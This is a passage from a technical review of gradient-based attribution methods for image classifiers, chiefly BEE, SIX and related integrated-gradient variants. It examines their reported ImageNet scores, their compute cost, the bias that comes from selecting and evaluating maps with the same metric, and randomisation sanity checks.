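*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead defines the end point by the model's prediction. Its path leads from the image towards one for which the model gives every class the same probability, so "no information" means that the prediction favours no class. Its clearest gains across six architectures were on one metric, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and it was only competitive on perturbation metrics.

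### Learning what to draw

After SIX, the group still chose among maps but changed how it drew baselines. In *Probabilistic Path Integration with Mixture of Baseline Distributions*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2024) combine several baseline distributions and learn how often to draw from each, with a separate mixture for every pairing of model architecture and metric.

For language models, the group chose a single family of noise. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, introduce RPI, which draws baselines for the model's attention scores from a Gaussian diffusion process:

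$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, A,\; (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, I\right)$$

A holds the real attention scores, and t is a random time step. Early steps add a little noise to A. As t increases, ᾱ_t shrinks until the baseline is almost pure noise. RPI then picks the best map the same way BEE does, using 24 baselines per text.

BEE goes back to a mixture and adapts it to the individual image. It treats the choice of baseline type as a problem of exploration and exploitation: it must try types whose value is uncertain while mostly using those that have worked. An auxiliary network, initially a copy of the classifier's backbone, summarises the image as a vector c. For each baseline type, BEE also keeps a normal distribution over a weight vector w, and the product c · w predicts how well that type will do on the image. Barkan and colleagues train it by repeating these steps:

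1. Draw a w for each type and choose the type with the highest c · w. A type with an uncertain w sometimes gets a high draw, so BEE continues to try it.
2. Draw a baseline of that type and compute a map.
3. Score the map and convert the score to a reward of 1 or −1. For continuous metrics, a score that ranks higher among earlier scores has a better chance of earning 1.
4. Adjust the auxiliary network and the mean of the chosen type's w to make the observed reward more probable, with a penalty for moving the mean far from its old value.
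5. Narrow the distribution of that w, so that later draws vary less.

Pretraining uses 5,000 images and runs separately for each metric. BEE can then draw from the learned mixture unchanged, or continue to update the distributions of w on the image it is explaining. In one example using the PIC metric, this fine-tuning favoured Gaussian noise for one photograph and blur for the other, where one showed a baboon and the other a basenji dog. The paper's text and the figure's caption give opposite accounts of which baseline was favoured for which animal.

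A more systematic test than the two photographs gives only modest support for tailoring the mixture to each image. A version of BEE that learns one mixture per metric, regardless of the image, scored within a point of pretrained BEE on seven of the eight metrics and was slightly better on PIC and AIC. Most of the benefit of learning therefore seems to come from matching the baseline type to the metric.

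### The cost of sampling

With 8 baselines and 10 steps per path, BEE needs 80 gradient evaluations per image at one layer. The evaluations are independent, so a large enough machine can run all 80 in one batch. Barkan and colleagues consider this feasible on their server, which has eight A100 GPUs and 640 GB of memory, and say the running time is comparable to IG's. A machine that could run only 16 at a time would need five batches. RPI uses 24 baselines and 30 steps, so it needs 720 evaluations. The group defends this number by arguing that people use explanations for debugging and auditing, where quality matters more than speed.

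SIX can need much more computation or time than this in two cases. Each training-data baseline requires 100 separate maps, or 1,000 evaluations at 10 steps per map. When fine-tuning on the image, the draws can't run in parallel because each depends on the reward for the previous one. Barkan and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning with 8 draws takes about eight times as long as IG.

That estimate covers making the maps but not scoring them. POS needs nine masked versions of the image for each map, so choosing among eight maps takes 72 passes through the whole network. ADP needs only one pass per map. For the last layer of a ResNet, the 80 path evaluations go through only the pooling and the final linear layer, so scoring the maps with a metric like POS probably takes more compute than making them. More draws improve the result, and pretrained BEE's DEL score falls from 11.19 at 8 draws to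 8.47 at 64, but the number of scoring passes grows in proportion.

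## Judging the reported gains

In the abstract of the SIX paper, Barkan and colleagues claim "superior performance" over leading explanation methods on several metrics and model architectures, but they give no figures there. The nearest substitute is BEE, SIX's successor, which also draws random baselines and keeps the best-scoring map. Barkan and colleagues left SIX out of the BEE comparisons, so all the scores below are for BEE or the group's fixed-baseline methods, IIA and DIX.

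### The scores

The BEE tests used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and five models: three convolutional networks (ResNet101, DenseNet201 and ConvNext-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small). For each image, BEE drew 8 baselines at the last layer and took 10 steps from each. These are the results on ResNet101, with arrows showing whether higher or lower is better:

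| Metric | IG | Grad-CAM | DIX, three layers | IIA, two integrals | IIA, three integrals | BEE, pretrained | BEE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG ↑ | 45.66 | 56.41 | 57.13 | 56.29 | 56.63 | 59.10 | 59.38 |
| POS ↓ | 17.24 | 17.82 | 17.11 | 16.62 | 16.19 | 13.69 | 13.47 |
| INS ↑ | 39.87 | 48.14 | 48.91 | 48.01 | 49.12 | 51.15 | 51.73 |
| DEL ↓ | 13.49 | 13.97 | 13.36 | 13.18 | 12.74 | 11.19 | 10.42 |
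| ADP ↓ | 37.52 | 17.87 | 16.02 | 12.79 | 12.84 | 11.35 | 11.09 |
| PIC ↑ | 19.94 | 36.69 | 37.29 | 42.96 | 42.91 | 48.22 | 48.86 |
| SIC ↑ | 54.67 | 76.91 | 78.12 | 78.52 | 79.92 | 81.23 | 81.51 |
| AIC ↑ | 51.92 | 74.36 | 76.34 | 75.49 | 76.12 | 78.45 | 79.21 |

BEE scores best on every metric, and fine-tuning on the individual image adds less than a point. The columns for DIX and for IIA with three integrals come from the group's earlier papers. Those papers report nearly the same scores for the older methods, so the columns should be comparable.

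The BEE paper includes only the two-integral version of IIA, which is usually the weaker one, so BEE's advantage looks a little larger than it would against the three-integral version. On ViT-Base, pretrained BEE leads two-integral IIA by 2.2 points on NEG and 4.8 on PIC, but leads three-integral IIA by only 0.5 and 0.6. On DenseNet201, three-integral IIA scores 51.86 on INS, slightly ahead of pretrained BEE's 51.63, though BEE does better on the other seven metrics.

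Without random baselines, the group's methods are not far ahead of Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017. DIX beats it by less than a point on NEG, POS, INS and DEL, and two-integral IIA falls slightly behind it on NEG and INS. These small gaps make sense on ResNet101, where the gradient g is constant within each channel at the last layer. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so here it averages g ∘ h over the channels, while the group's formula with a zero baseline averages g ∘ h²/2. The main difference is that the group's formula squares the activations h. Two-integral IIA, which also integrates over the image, does clearly better than Grad-CAM on ADP and PIC.

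BEE leads Grad-CAM by a larger margin, 2.7 points on NEG and 4.1 on POS. DIX already uses the internal layers and the product, so most of BEE's lead must come from something BEE adds to them.

### Where the gain comes from

Barkan and colleagues tested some of BEE's components separately on ResNet101. In one test they integrated over pixels, as IG does, but used BEE's sampling, fine-tuning and selection. The table compares this with the last-layer version of IG, which uses a single baseline.

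| Method | NEG ↑ | POS ↓ | ADP ↓ | SIC ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 45.66 | 17.24 | 37.52 | 54.67 |
| IG with BEE's sampling and selection | 51.26 | 16.10 | 21.43 | 70.62 |
| IG on the last layer, one baseline | 55.41 | 17.39 | 17.21 | 76.85 |
| BEE, fine-tuned | 59.38 | 13.47 | 11.09 | 81.51 |

Moving to the last layer improves NEG, ADP and SIC more than sampling and selection do. It doesn't improve POS, which improves only when BEE selects among several maps.

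The last two rows suggest that sampling and selection improve NEG and POS by about 4 points each, but BEE also multiplies each gradient by the representation, which ordinary IG does not. In the DIX experiments, this multiplication improved both metrics by about a point. A similar effect here would leave roughly 3 points for sampling and selection.

Even that correction may be unnecessary. Six of the eight scores for "IG on the last layer" match those of single-layer DIX to two decimal places, and the other two differ by less than 0.1. Single-layer DIX includes the product, so if the two rows describe the same method, all 4 points come from sampling and selection.

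These experiments still don't show whether BEE does better because random baselines give better maps on average or because it makes eight attempts and keeps the best. Telling these apart would require the score of a single random draw, or of the average of all eight maps. The BEE paper reports neither for the full method.

### What more draws buy

The paper does report what happens as the number of draws rises from 4 to 64, and this allows a rough estimate of what a single draw would score. Suppose that an image's candidate maps have scores scattered in a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For a metric where lower is better, the expected score of the best of T maps is

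$$\mu - s\, e_T$$

where e_T is the expected maximum of T draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.42 for 8 and 2.34 for 64. For NEG, where higher is better, the minus becomes a plus. Fitting μ and s to pretrained BEE's scores at 4 and 64 draws gives these estimates for the rest:

| Draws | POS, reported | POS, estimated | NEG, reported | NEG, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
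| 1 | – | 18.5 | – | 55.9 |
| 4 | 15.42 | fitted | 58.39 | fitted |
| 8 | 13.69 | 14.2 | 59.10 | 59.3 |
| 16 | 12.84 | 13.2 | 59.65 | 60.2 |
| 32 | 12.09 | 12.3 | 60.91 | 60.9 |
| 64 | 11.43 | 11.4 | 61.57 | 61.6 |

The estimates stay within about half a point of the reported scores. A single random draw would score about 18.5 on POS by these estimates, worse than Grad-CAM (17.82) and a single fixed baseline at the same layer (17.39). On NEG it would score about 55.9, between the fixed baseline (55.41) and Grad-CAM (56.41). So a typical random baseline is probably no better than a fixed one, and BEE's lead on these metrics probably comes from having several maps to choose from.

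The model is crude, since scores for one image are not normally distributed, particularly on POS, where the classifier is either right or wrong at each of nine masking levels. The figures for one draw also lie outside the range of the data. A real test with one draw would take little compute and would show whether those figures are right.

BEE's ranking also depends on the number of draws. With 4 draws, pretrained BEE scores 13.24 on ADP and 77.72 on SIC, behind two-integral IIA on both. With 64, it scores 8.42 and 82.14. Anyone comparing BEE or SIX with another method therefore needs to know how many maps each result was selected from.

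### Choosing and grading with the same metric

The main objection to these results is that the same metric is used to select the map and to evaluate it. Grad-CAM produces one map per image, while BEE produces eight and reports the best score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, even if the method is no better than its rivals.

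The chosen map's better score is reproducible, because a deletion test on a fixed image and map gives the same result every time. But the score can't establish that the map is a better explanation in any respect other than the one it was selected for.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. For someone who wants a small set of pixels whose removal makes the model fail, searching for one is reasonable, and a low DEL score means the search succeeded. Most users want to know more generally what the model relied on. For them the metric is only a proxy, and the harder a method searches for a good score, the more likely it is to find a map that scores well without showing what the model relied on.

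Selecting on ADP, for example, favours candidates that hide very little, because a mask that hides nothing gets a perfect score. Random baselines can produce such masks when they give a cell a strongly negative score. If a map has the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −9, and the evaluator rescales them to run from 0 to 1, they become 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0. Used as a mask, these values black out one cell and leave the rest nearly untouched. On ResNet101's 7 × 7 grid, one cell is about 2% of the image. BEE's fall in ADP from 13.24 to 8.42 as draws increase may therefore partly reflect maps that hide less. Reporting the average brightness of the selected masks would be one way to check.

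In reply to the general objection, Barkan and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a best metric and that different metrics favour different maps. They therefore think it makes sense to adapt the explanation to whichever metric the user cares about. Until there is a consensus, they consider BEE "a valuable tool for adapting explanations per metric".

The disagreement they describe is real. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) found that different evaluation methods give inconsistent scores to the same explanations on ImageNet. In the DIX results for ResNet101, for example, averaging two layers beat averaging three on POS, DEL, ADP and PIC but did worse on NEG, INS, SIC and AIC. Explanation methods also disagree with one another, often enough that researchers call this the disagreement problem.

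But disagreement between metrics is also a reason to distrust a map chosen for its score on one of them. If DEL and NEG rank maps differently, a map chosen for its DEL score may do badly on NEG. Readers can't see this in the BEE tables because BEE picks a map for each metric separately. The eight scores in its column can describe eight different maps of one image, whereas Grad-CAM's eight all describe the same map. A user who needs a single map can't expect it to achieve all of BEE's scores.

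Barkan and colleagues suggest training BEE on a reward that combines several metrics to produce one map that scores well on all of them, but they warn that improving one metric may worsen another.

### A fairer comparison

A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of attempts. Barkan and colleagues did part of this by applying BEE's sampling and selection to three methods that integrate over pixels: IG, Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, and Guided IG, which bends the path to avoid regions with high gradients. All three improved on all eight metrics. The best of them was usually Guided IG:

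| Metric | Fine-tuned BEE's lead over ordinary Guided IG | Lead when both select from 8 maps |
|---|---|---|
| NEG | 15.4 | 7.6 |
| POS | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| ADP | 24.2 | 9.4 |
| SIC | 26.5 | 6.2 |

When the methods were treated equally, BEE's lead shrank by about half on NEG and three quarters on SIC. The remaining lead presumably comes mostly from using internal layers.

The paper doesn't include a harder test, which would be to give Grad-CAM the same selection step. An experimenter could produce eight Grad-CAM maps by using different layers or adding a little noise to the activations, then pick the best one with the same metric. If this helped Grad-CAM as much as selection seems to help last-layer integration, by 3 to 4 points, Grad-CAM would score 59.4 to 60.4 on NEG and 13.8 to 14.8 on POS. That would put it level with BEE or slightly ahead on NEG, and slightly behind on POS. The gain could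 be smaller, because noisy copies of one Grad-CAM map may be too similar to offer much choice.

The average of BEE's own eight maps would be another useful control, since averaging reduced noise in Jeon and colleagues' random-path method. If the average did as well as the selected map, scoring the candidates would be unnecessary.

The experimenter should also choose the map with one metric and grade it with another that works differently. POS and DEL both black out the highest-ranked pixels first, so a map chosen on DEL will probably do well on POS for the same reasons, good or bad. SIC pairs better with DEL because it starts from a blurred image and restores pixels. A test with a known answer would be better still. For example, if a network relies on a corner of each image that encodes the label, a good map has to highlight that corner.

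Attribution maps can be tested without altering the image by comparing them with human-drawn outlines of objects. The group did this on three datasets in its earlier papers. With ResNet101 on ImageNet images, three-layer DIX correctly classified 73.17% of pixels as object or background and three-integral IIA 73.31%, against 71.96% for Grad-CAM++. The BEE paper doesn't include this comparison. The group rightly cautions that a map can find the object without explaining the prediction, since a model may rely on the background, which an accurate map would then highlight.

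With 50,000 images, the sampling error of an average score is at most about 0.2 points, so BEE's lead is not an accident of which photographs were in the test. But BEE also has randomness of its own, and the tables give only one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Barkan and colleagues used last-layer IG instead of BEE when they tested the number of integration steps, specifically to avoid inconsistency from this randomness. Without repeated runs, small differences between versions of BEE, such as the 0.3 points on NEG between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions, are weak evidence that one version is better.

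Repeated runs should vary the model's training as well as the baselines, because a method that scores best on one trained copy of ResNet101 might not do so on another. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that image gradients vary considerably between networks that differ only in training randomness, such as their starting weights. Grad-CAM, IG and several other methods can also give qualitatively different explanations for such networks.

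### Checks with random weights

None of these comparisons would reveal that a method was only locating the object, regardless of the model. A common test for this is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones. This should greatly change an explanation of the model, but it would not change the output of an edge detector.

The group ran this check on DIX and IIA, using VGG-19, an older convolutional network. In one version they randomised the layers' weights cumulatively, starting at the output and continuing for up to 16 layers. In the other they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. They compared the maps before and after by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, and averaged it over 50,000 images. The correlation fell as they randomised more layers and was also low when they randomised only one.

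*Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) describes a second check on IIA, which uses random labels instead of random weights. The group shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, and its IIA maps had very low correlations with those of a normally trained network. DIX gave the same result.

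Both methods passed, which is good evidence that their maps depend on what the model has learned. But VGG-19 is not one of the five models in the main comparisons, and the group doesn't report this check on a transformer, where the maps come from attention matrices.

Barkan and colleagues report no randomisation check for BEE, and the SIX abstract doesn't mention one. The results for DIX probably carry over to a single SIX map, because SIX computes each map in much the same way as DIX, but they may not carry over to the map that SIX selects.

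Random baselines also make the check harder to interpret. Two SIX maps of the same image and trained model can differ because they start from different baselines, so the baselines alone could cause a low correlation after the weights are randomised. The experimenter would have to measure how well two independent runs on the trained model agree, then look for a clear drop below that level. Running the selection step on the randomised model would also be useful. If picking the best of eight maps improved the scores about as much there as on the trained model, much of the improvement would not depend on what the model had learned.
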